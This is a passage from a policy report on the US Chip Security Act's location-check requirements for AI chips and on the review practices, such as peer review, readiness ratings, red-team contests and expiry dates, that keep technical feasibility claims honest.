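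The office also estimates that the Act would cost private companies less than a legal threshold of $214 million a year, a finding both sides could misuse. It covers only companies that don't need an export licence and would have to supply information. The office doesn't count licence conditions as a mandate, because no exporter is entitled to a licence. The estimate therefore doesn't show whether the industry's cost of building chip security mechanisms would be above or below that threshold.

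### If the Secretary finds nothing feasible

The June text orders the Secretary to recommend a set of mechanisms and has no provision for a study that finds none. The requirement applies only as far as it is consistent with the recommendations, so it could have no effect if the report recommended nothing.

That outcome would be hard to justify, because the definition includes inspections, which officials already carry out. A Secretary could more plausibly find that ping-based checks weren't ready and recommend attestations for nearly everyone. The Act would then formally be in force but would detect little. A Secretary who wanted a quick success could make the opposite mistake and declare pings effective based on demonstrations with cooperative owners.

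In either case, the Commerce Secretary judges feasibility. He or she must consult the secretaries of State, Defense and Energy, but they have no veto. Courts could do little, because the June text applies section 1762 of the Export Control Reform Act, which exempts export-control decisions from the federal law normally used to challenge an agency's reasoning or make it meet a deadline. Neither a chip company nor a supporter of location checks could therefore count on a ruling like the one carmakers won against EPA in 1973.

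Congress could still hold hearings, withhold money or pass another law, though getting the Secretary's attention may take effort. Mollman and Feldman reported that in early December 2026 the Senate Banking Committee authorised a subpoena for the current Secretary, Howard Lutnick, in case he did not appear voluntarily on 17 December. The committee was investigating Nvidia's business, not the feasibility of chip tracking, but Lutnick's department would write the study.

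A fallback would give the Secretary less freedom to let the requirement lapse. For example, Congress could require random inspections of exports to high-risk countries after one year if the Secretary had not recommended anything better. Then a late or negative report would not suspend the whole requirement.

### Should NIST review the technology first?

The trade associations wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, to review the technology before Congress imposed any mandate. NIST is a sensible choice because it sells no chips and has long experience testing security products. It could publish the distances and errors that Nvidia has not published. The June text does not name NIST for a role, but the Commerce Secretary could assign it the work without a new law.

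One NIST project shows both the value of its reviews and why supporters worry about them. In 2016, NIST invited cryptographers to submit encryption methods that could resist quantum computers. In 2022, after years of public scrutiny, two researchers broke one of the remaining candidates in about an hour on an ordinary processor. The open review caught a fault that a quick endorsement would have missed, but NIST didn't publish the first finished standards until 2024, nearly eight years after the process began. A location check is a much smaller project, and measuring how well it works shouldn't take nearly that long, but agreeing on an industry standard might, especially if the companies that control the firmware were in no hurry.

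In 2003 Congress put a short study-first provision in the CAN-SPAM Act, a law on unwanted email. The provision covered a do-not-email registry, which would have to work even when spammers tried to cheat. Millions of Americans had just joined the national do-not-call registry for telemarketing, and many legislators wanted the same for email. The Act gave the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) six months to produce a plan and timetable for the email registry and to report any technical, security or enforcement concerns. The FTC could set up the registry after nine months but didn't have to.

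The FTC reported on time, in June 2004, and advised against the registry. There was no reliable way to prove who had sent an email, so spammers could ignore the list without getting caught. They might also use it as a directory of working addresses, so the registry could have increased spam. The FTC recommended developing ways to authenticate senders first, and that November it held a meeting on the subject with NIST.

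In six months, the FTC found the weakness that a dishonest user would exploit and identified the missing component, which is good evidence that a study doesn't have to become an indefinite delay. But the result also justifies the supporters' fear. Sender authentication spread over the next two decades, and by 2024 Google and Yahoo required it of bulk senders, yet the United States still has no do-not-email registry. There may be good reasons for that, since spam filters also improved, but the 2003 Act had no clause requiring the FTC to revisit the question once the missing component existed.

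The June text is better in this respect because it requires new assessments every year from the second year to the fifth, but it is worse in that it does not require the first study to cover how somebody would cheat.

Congress could accept the industry's choice of reviewer but set a time limit on the review. NIST could have the 210 days to measure a location check on chips in several countries and to let outsiders attack it. Meanwhile, the Commerce Department would prepare inspections that would begin at one year regardless of the test. The associations would get an independent test before any requirement for pings, and a slow test would no longer postpone all enforcement. Rehman adds that the Act's deadlines are only upper limits, so the Secretary could act sooner if the results came early.

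### Where the Act stands in the defence bill

In July 2026 the House passed its $1.15 trillion version of the defence bill by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026). That month, Senate leaders planned to add the Chip Security Act and two related measures to their own version through a manager's amendment, a package of changes put together by a bill's managers. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) called this "a big win for China hawks". China's government denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026). The full Senate didn't begin debating the bill, and on 23 July senators withdrew the motion to take it up (BillTrack50, 2026).

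Negotiations over a combined bill continued into the winter. The three chip measures needed one last approval, from Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee. He first signalled his support on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reported the next day that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the measures and would probably release the text within days.

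As of 6 December 2026, the Act was in the agreed package but was not law. Both chambers still had to pass the combined bill, and the president had to sign it. This was likely, since Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. Faisal describes the Act as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which suggests that companies would still have alternatives to pings. Neither Faisal nor Political Wire specifies whether the negotiators kept the 210-day study, the limit based on its recommendations or the one-year deadline.

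## Which review practices keep feasibility claims honest?

Under the Chip Security Act, officials would study the feasibility of location checks only after Congress had voted. Researchers and advocates could have their claims checked much earlier, before publication. Engineers, auditors and scientific bodies already use several suitable practices, but leading AI policy organisations have published few rules that require them. Evidence on how well these practices work comes mostly from medicine and weapons programmes.

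### Review by engineers, one component at a time

Peer review means having a draft checked before publication by specialists who had no part in producing it. The White House budget office (OMB) uses roughly this definition in its rules for federal science. For a claim about a chip mechanism, one reviewer should understand chip hardware and another should know how attackers defeat it. A network engineer would probably have caught Dorsey's statement that attackers can only add delay to a signal. A hardware engineer would have questioned the description of a chip's key as "unextractable" in GeoComply's paper with the American Security Fund. A policy specialist could easily miss both errors because both claims are nearly right.

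Reviewers can do more if authors rate the maturity of each component separately. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), an early memo on the sealed-box design, did this with coloured text, from red for technology readiness level 2 to blue for level 6. The goal was for every component to reach at least level 7. The idea is good, but the colours disappear when somebody copies the text or prints it in black and white, and every component then looks equally ready. Putting a number beside each component would avoid this problem.

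The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, offers a more thorough method in its *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020). Assessors identify a system's "critical technologies", the parts it depends on that are either new or "used in a new or novel way". By that definition, a familiar technology such as message signing can need a fresh assessment when the signed messages come from a chip in a smuggler's hands.

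A readiness level doesn't show how hard the next step will be, and GAO describes a separate five-point scale for that. A useful maturity statement would therefore give the level, the next test and the work needed to pass it.

This kind of review can support a claim as well as weaken it. In 2018 the US Navy paid two contractors to demonstrate prototypes of a radar-jamming system. The contractors assessed their own technology, and a separate Navy team then checked their assessments. The team confirmed that the technology was available, and the Navy used this result to justify a faster development programme.

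### Paying people to break a prototype

Reviewers can't find every flaw an attacker would by only reading a design. In 2020 DARPA, the US military's research agency, invited outside hackers to attack prototype hack-resistant processors it had funded, and paid for each valid flaw. More than 500 people spent about 13,000 hours and found ten vulnerabilities, seven of them critical. DARPA could then describe how the processors had held up against a known amount of effort, which is far more informative than calling them secure.

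The hackers reached the processors over the internet, so the contest didn't test the physical attacks a smuggler could make. A contest for location checks or compute meters would need to give attackers the hardware, and its organisers should publish the attackers' budget, time and equipment with the result. Longview Philanthropy has offered to fund such tests. They would expose exaggerated claims about how well a mechanism withstands opponents better than any other practice, but they require a prototype.

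### Expiry dates and corrections

Even an accurate readiness claim goes out of date. Avellar and Grunewald make theirs easy to check later by defining "near-term" as about one year and dating their account of the Bureau of Industry and Security's difficulties to July 2026. By contrast, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) estimates that governments could verify rules on AI in data centres "within a few years if serious efforts are made". Stating the condition is honest, but the few years have no starting date, and if governments still can't verify such rules by 2035, a defender of the estimate can attribute the failure to a lack of serious effort.

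Authors could avoid this by giving each claim an expiry date, after which nobody should repeat it without checking. The flexHEG team did make a testable forecast, that a consolidated research effort could produce "compelling prototypes" by the end of 2025. They also wanted a chip that even a highly sophisticated attacker couldn't tamper with and still use. No public account describes a prototype that meets this standard. The memo still gives the 2025 date without saying what happened.

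Published corrections would help with errors and with estimates that have changed. A dated note on IAPS's 2024 location paper, for example, might have stopped Ansari from repeating its outdated cost estimate.

However, many people never see a correction. In 1998 John Budd and colleagues reported on 235 retracted medical articles. They examined 299 citations that other researchers made to these articles after the retractions, and only 19 mentioned the retraction. Online journals now make such notices easier to find, but a policy brief saved on an aide's computer won't include later corrections.

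### Disclosing interests and approving summaries

Disclosure should cover products as well as grants. Readers of the GeoComply paper could have learned from one line on its first page that the company sells location checks for AI chips.

Disclosure doesn't remove the bias. Sunita Sah, who studies conflicts of interest, told a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023) that disclosure improves advice only where advisers are expected to put their clients, patients or readers first. Advocacy groups often exist to get a bill passed, so disclosure may do more to alert their readers than to change what they write.

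The last practice is to have a paper's technical authors approve every shorter version of it, including the press release, the table of ratings and the one-page brief. They would be well placed to notice when a shorter version leaves out an adversary or a condition. Rachel Adams and colleagues tested something similar in a randomised trial, published in 2019, of 312 health press releases from nine British press offices. They edited some of the releases so that the claims matched the evidence. News headlines matched the evidence in 56 per cent of cases for the edited releases, compared with 52 per cent for the others. The gain was small, partly because press offices didn't always use the edits, but the more accurate releases did not appear to get less coverage.

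Publishers sometimes review short texts less than long ones. The research institute RTI requires at least two expert reviews for most publications but only one for policy briefs, according to RTI Press' *Information and Instructions for Reviewers*. This is reasonable when a brief repeats a reviewed report, but legislators are more likely to read the brief than the report.

### What four AI policy organisations require

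| Organisation | Published rule on technical review | Published rules on money and conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| RAND | Peer review of every research report | Discloses funding; staff must disclose conflicts; screens projects |
| CNAS | None in its *Frequently Asked Questions* | Keeps editorial control; lists donors of $250 or more; doesn't lobby |
| IAPS | None in its governance statement | Takes no money from for-profit organisations |
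| GovAI | None in its conflict-of-interest policy | Takes no donations from for-profit organisations; staff withdraw from decisions where they have a conflict |

RAND has the most detailed public standards of the four. Its *Standards for High-Quality and Objective Research and Analysis*, first issued in 1997 and last revised in 2022, asks research teams to report their assumptions, limitations and sources of support as fully as feasible. Reviewers apply the standards when a project starts, while it is under way and when the product is finished. The early checks matter because a reviewer who sees only a finished report can correct its wording but can't add a test that nobody ran. RAND's *Research Integrity* adds the rules on conflicts of interest.

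RAND uses reviewers from inside and outside the organisation. In one report, it names both peer reviewers, Ben Buchanan and Sasha Romanosky, so readers can look up their expertise. RAND promises peer review for its research report series, but it issued its January 2024 study of chip mechanisms as a working paper, so readers can't assume the study went through the same process.

Peer review doesn't always remove claims of readiness. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes buildings that would protect AI models from the most advanced state attackers. Its summary claims that such centres "can be implemented today using proven technologies", then recommends detailed design and prototyping. Both statements could be true if "proven" describes components such as one-way data links. A legislator would more likely think it describes the whole building, which still needs a prototype.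 The reviewers either missed this ambiguity or didn't review the summary.

CNAS's *Frequently Asked Questions* states that authors' conclusions are their own and that donors must accept CNAS's full control over content. IAPS answers to the board of Rethink Priorities, which handles its operations. These arrangements protect researchers from pressure, but they don't ensure that anyone checks the engineering.

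GovAI, an AI governance research organisation based in London, has a similar policy. It still names the charity Effective Ventures as GovAI's sponsor, although GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) calls 2025 its first full year as an independent organisation, so an expiry date would also be useful for policies.

GovAI's practice can be stricter than its published rules. For a December 2025 report on AI and bioterrorism, six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with strong records in prediction contests) reviewed the author's estimates and gave their own. Their median estimates were similar to his, though all were very uncertain. Asking reviewers for their own numbers would also suit forecasts about chips, where authors often give a single timetable.

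CNAS and IAPS may also review their reports without publishing a rule, and think tank authors often thank outside readers by name. But without a published rule, an aide can't tell whether a security engineer read a particular paper. On Think Tanks, a website about think tanks, describes a mandatory written process that specifies which products need review, who chooses the reviewers and what criteria they use. Any of the four organisations could publish such a process. None of the documents in the table requires a separate maturity rating for each component, an expiry date or a correction when a forecast fails.

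### Bodies that assess technology for legislators

GAO's best-known check on a readiness claim concerned Future Combat Systems, the US Army's plan for 14 weapon systems joined by a network. In March 2008, GAO reported that 42 of the programme's 44 critical technologies were not yet mature, although the Army had spent five years and $12 billion and was halfway through its schedule and budget. The government later cancelled the programme, which GAO attributes to technical problems, cost, the Army's buying strategy and weak oversight. GAO's count was only one influence, but it gave Congress a figure to compare with the Army's assurances and to check again the following year.

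The count would have been more useful if it had been done before the Army spent the $12 billion. Federal law now bars a major defence programme from entering full development until an official certifies, based on an independent review, that its technology has worked in a relevant environment. No equivalent law applies when Congress requires private companies to install a technology.

GAO also writes technology assessments for Congress. GAO said its plan for a dedicated team included short, quick products and policy options for legislators. It consulted outside experts and the public when it wrote its handbook for these assessments. A committee could ask the team to review location checks, as the trade associations wanted NIST to do.

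The National Academies, a private non-profit that advises the US government, publish both consensus study reports and records of workshops. For a consensus study report, they appoint a committee of experts to agree on findings, and other experts independently review the draft. The Academies explain that the report represents their official position. In a workshop record, each speaker's views are their own. Sah's remark about disclosure comes from a workshop record, so citing it as a finding of the Academies would give it too much authority.

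The InterAcademy Council, which wrote reports on behalf of science academies around the world, asked reviewers whether the evidence was sound, not whether they agreed with the findings, and appointed two monitors to oversee the review. Other organisations could do the same, so that an engineer who opposes the Chip Security Act could still confirm that a location test was well designed.

From 1972 to 1995 Congress had its own body for this work, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, oversaw it. Its staff produced about 750 reports. In 1984, while President Reagan was promoting a missile shield in space, OTA published a paper in which the physicist Ashton Carter concluded that a near-perfect shield was so unlikely that it "should not serve as the basis of public expectation or national policy". The Pentagon asked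 OTA to withdraw the paper, and OTA refused.

A new Republican majority in Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1995, saving about $20 million a year. Critics had complained that OTA's reports arrived too late for votes and duplicated other work, and some thought it was biased against Republican policies. A review body that legislators fund can lose its budget if they are dissatisfied with its work.

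Smaller questions are easier to review quickly. The California Council on Science and Technology reviews more than 100 bills a year for the state legislature. For its full reports, it also uses outside experts, whose names it keeps confidential until publication.

### How many mistakes do reviewers find?

To test peer review, Sara Schroter and colleagues (2008) planted nine major errors in each of three medical papers and sent them to 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. On the first paper, the reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine, or 29 per cent. Training the reviewers made little difference.

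Using more reviewers should help. If three people each had a 29 per cent chance of finding a given error, independently of one another, the chance that at least one would find it is:

1 − (1 − 0.29)³ ≈ 0.64

In practice the figure would often be lower, because reviewers with similar training tend to miss the same errors. Three policy specialists might all overlook a flaw in how a chip stores its key, so adding a security engineer to the panel is probably more useful than adding another policy specialist.

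An older experiment is more relevant to overstatement. William Baxt and colleagues (1998) sent an invented drug trial to reviewers for an emergency medicine journal. Two-thirds of the 203 who reviewed it didn't notice that the results failed to support the conclusions.

Review seems better at moderating claims than at finding hidden faults. Steven Goodman and colleagues (1994) compared 111 medical papers before and after review and editing at the *Annals of Internal Medicine*. Quality improved modestly overall, and some of the largest gains were in how authors discussed limitations, generalised from their results and worded their conclusions, which is where readiness claims usually go wrong. But the journal's editors also worked on the papers, so the gains can't be attributed to reviewers alone.

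Evidence on maturity ratings comes from GAO's comparison of four products. The Comanche helicopter and an anti-tank weapon started development with key technologies at levels 2 to 5. The Comanche's costs rose by 101 per cent and its schedule slipped by 120 per cent, compared with 88 and 62 per cent for the anti-tank weapon. A satellite and a Jaguar car, whose new technologies started at levels 6 and 8, had no overruns or delays. It is plausible that starting with less mature technology leads to overruns and delays, but four products are too few to prove it, and GAO acknowledges that changes in funding and scope also affected the Comanche.

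Direct evidence from AI policy is scarce. No published study appears to have compared AI policy reports that engineers reviewed with reports they didn't, or checked how many forecasts about chip mechanisms came true. A study of forecast accuracy could start with the forecasts already published, several of which have target dates before 2030.

### Delay, interested reviewers and secret designs

Review can outlast a legislative opening. The journal International Security's *Submission Guidelines* tell authors to expect at least eight months between submission and publication. The decision normally takes no more than three to four of those months, and editing and publication take up the rest. A think tank could ask two engineers to check a ten-page paper in two weeks. If a vote were less than two weeks away, it could publish the paper marked as unreviewed, with an early expiry date.

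Independent reviewers are hard to find because many of the people who understand Nvidia's firmware work for Nvidia, used to work there, or work for companies that compete with it or want to sell it something. Excluding all of them would leave reviewers who know too little. An organisation could instead choose reviewers whose interests conflict, such as an engineer from a chipmaker and one from a tracking company, add a university researcher with no stake, and publish their names and ties. If both engineers agree that a test was sound, that is stronger evidence than either one's approval alone.

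Secrecy is the hardest problem to avoid. Chipmakers don't publish full designs, partly because rivals and attackers would study them, so an outsider may be unable to check how a chip protects its key. The US government handles a similar problem when it certifies cryptographic devices. An accredited laboratory examines the design in confidence, and NIST and its Canadian counterpart review the results before issuing a public certificate. A laboratory could test a location check this way without revealing the circuit. But the manufacturer pays the laboratory, and companies have often waited more than a year for a certificate.

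Outsiders can test some claims without access to the design. They can measure how quickly a rented chip replies, or try to fool the check. If a company refuses both kinds of test, a reviewer should record that the company's word is the only evidence for its claim.

### A review form for one invented claim

Suppose a think tank drafts a two-page brief headlined "AI chips can already report their own training runs, so regulators could enforce compute limits within a year." The brief relies on a trial in which the think tank's own researchers installed logging software on 64 rented chips for two weeks. Colleagues carried out 30 training runs, and the software recorded 29. A start-up that sells the software paid a third of the trial's cost.

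The trial, the funding and the reviewers are invented, but the form draws on published work. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* treats verifiable reporting of training runs as an open research question, so a reviewer should be suspicious of the word "already" in claims about such reporting. The form covers the five parts of a readiness claim, then adds the practices described above.

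| Question | Reviewer's answer |
|---|---|
| What is the job? | Recording training runs and adding up their computation. The trial tested only the recording. |
| Who is the opponent? | The headline implies developers who want to exceed a limit. The trial had only willing colleagues. |
| At what scale? | 64 chips in one cluster. A run near a legal limit might use thousands, spread over several cloud companies, and Ansari notes that this makes training harder to recognise. |
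| By what date? | A year is plausible for voluntary logs. A secure meter might take 18 months to four years after chip firms commit to it, plus years to spread. |
| How mature is each component? | Counters: already in chips, but built for debugging. Recognising training: deployable where users cooperate, near-term where they don't. Secure metering: requires R&D. |
| Who has tried to defeat it? | Nobody. Next test: give a paid team a month to hide a run. |
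| Who reviewed the claim? | A chip designer who used to work for a chipmaker, and a security engineer with no ties to the companies involved. |
| Who has an interest? | The start-up. Name it, its product and its payment on the first page. |
| When does the claim expire? | 30 June 2027, or when the paid team reports, if sooner. |
| How will readers learn of changes? | A dated note at the top of the online brief, and an email to every office that received it. |
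| Who approved the short version? | The two researchers who ran the trial, after reading the headline and press release. |
| Decision | Rewrite the headline before publication. |

The researchers could then publish this instead:

> In a two-week trial, software recorded 29 of 30 training runs on 64 chips whose users cooperated. The software could support voluntary reporting within a year. Nobody has tested it against a developer trying to hide a run, and enforcing a limit would probably require chips more secure than any now on sale.
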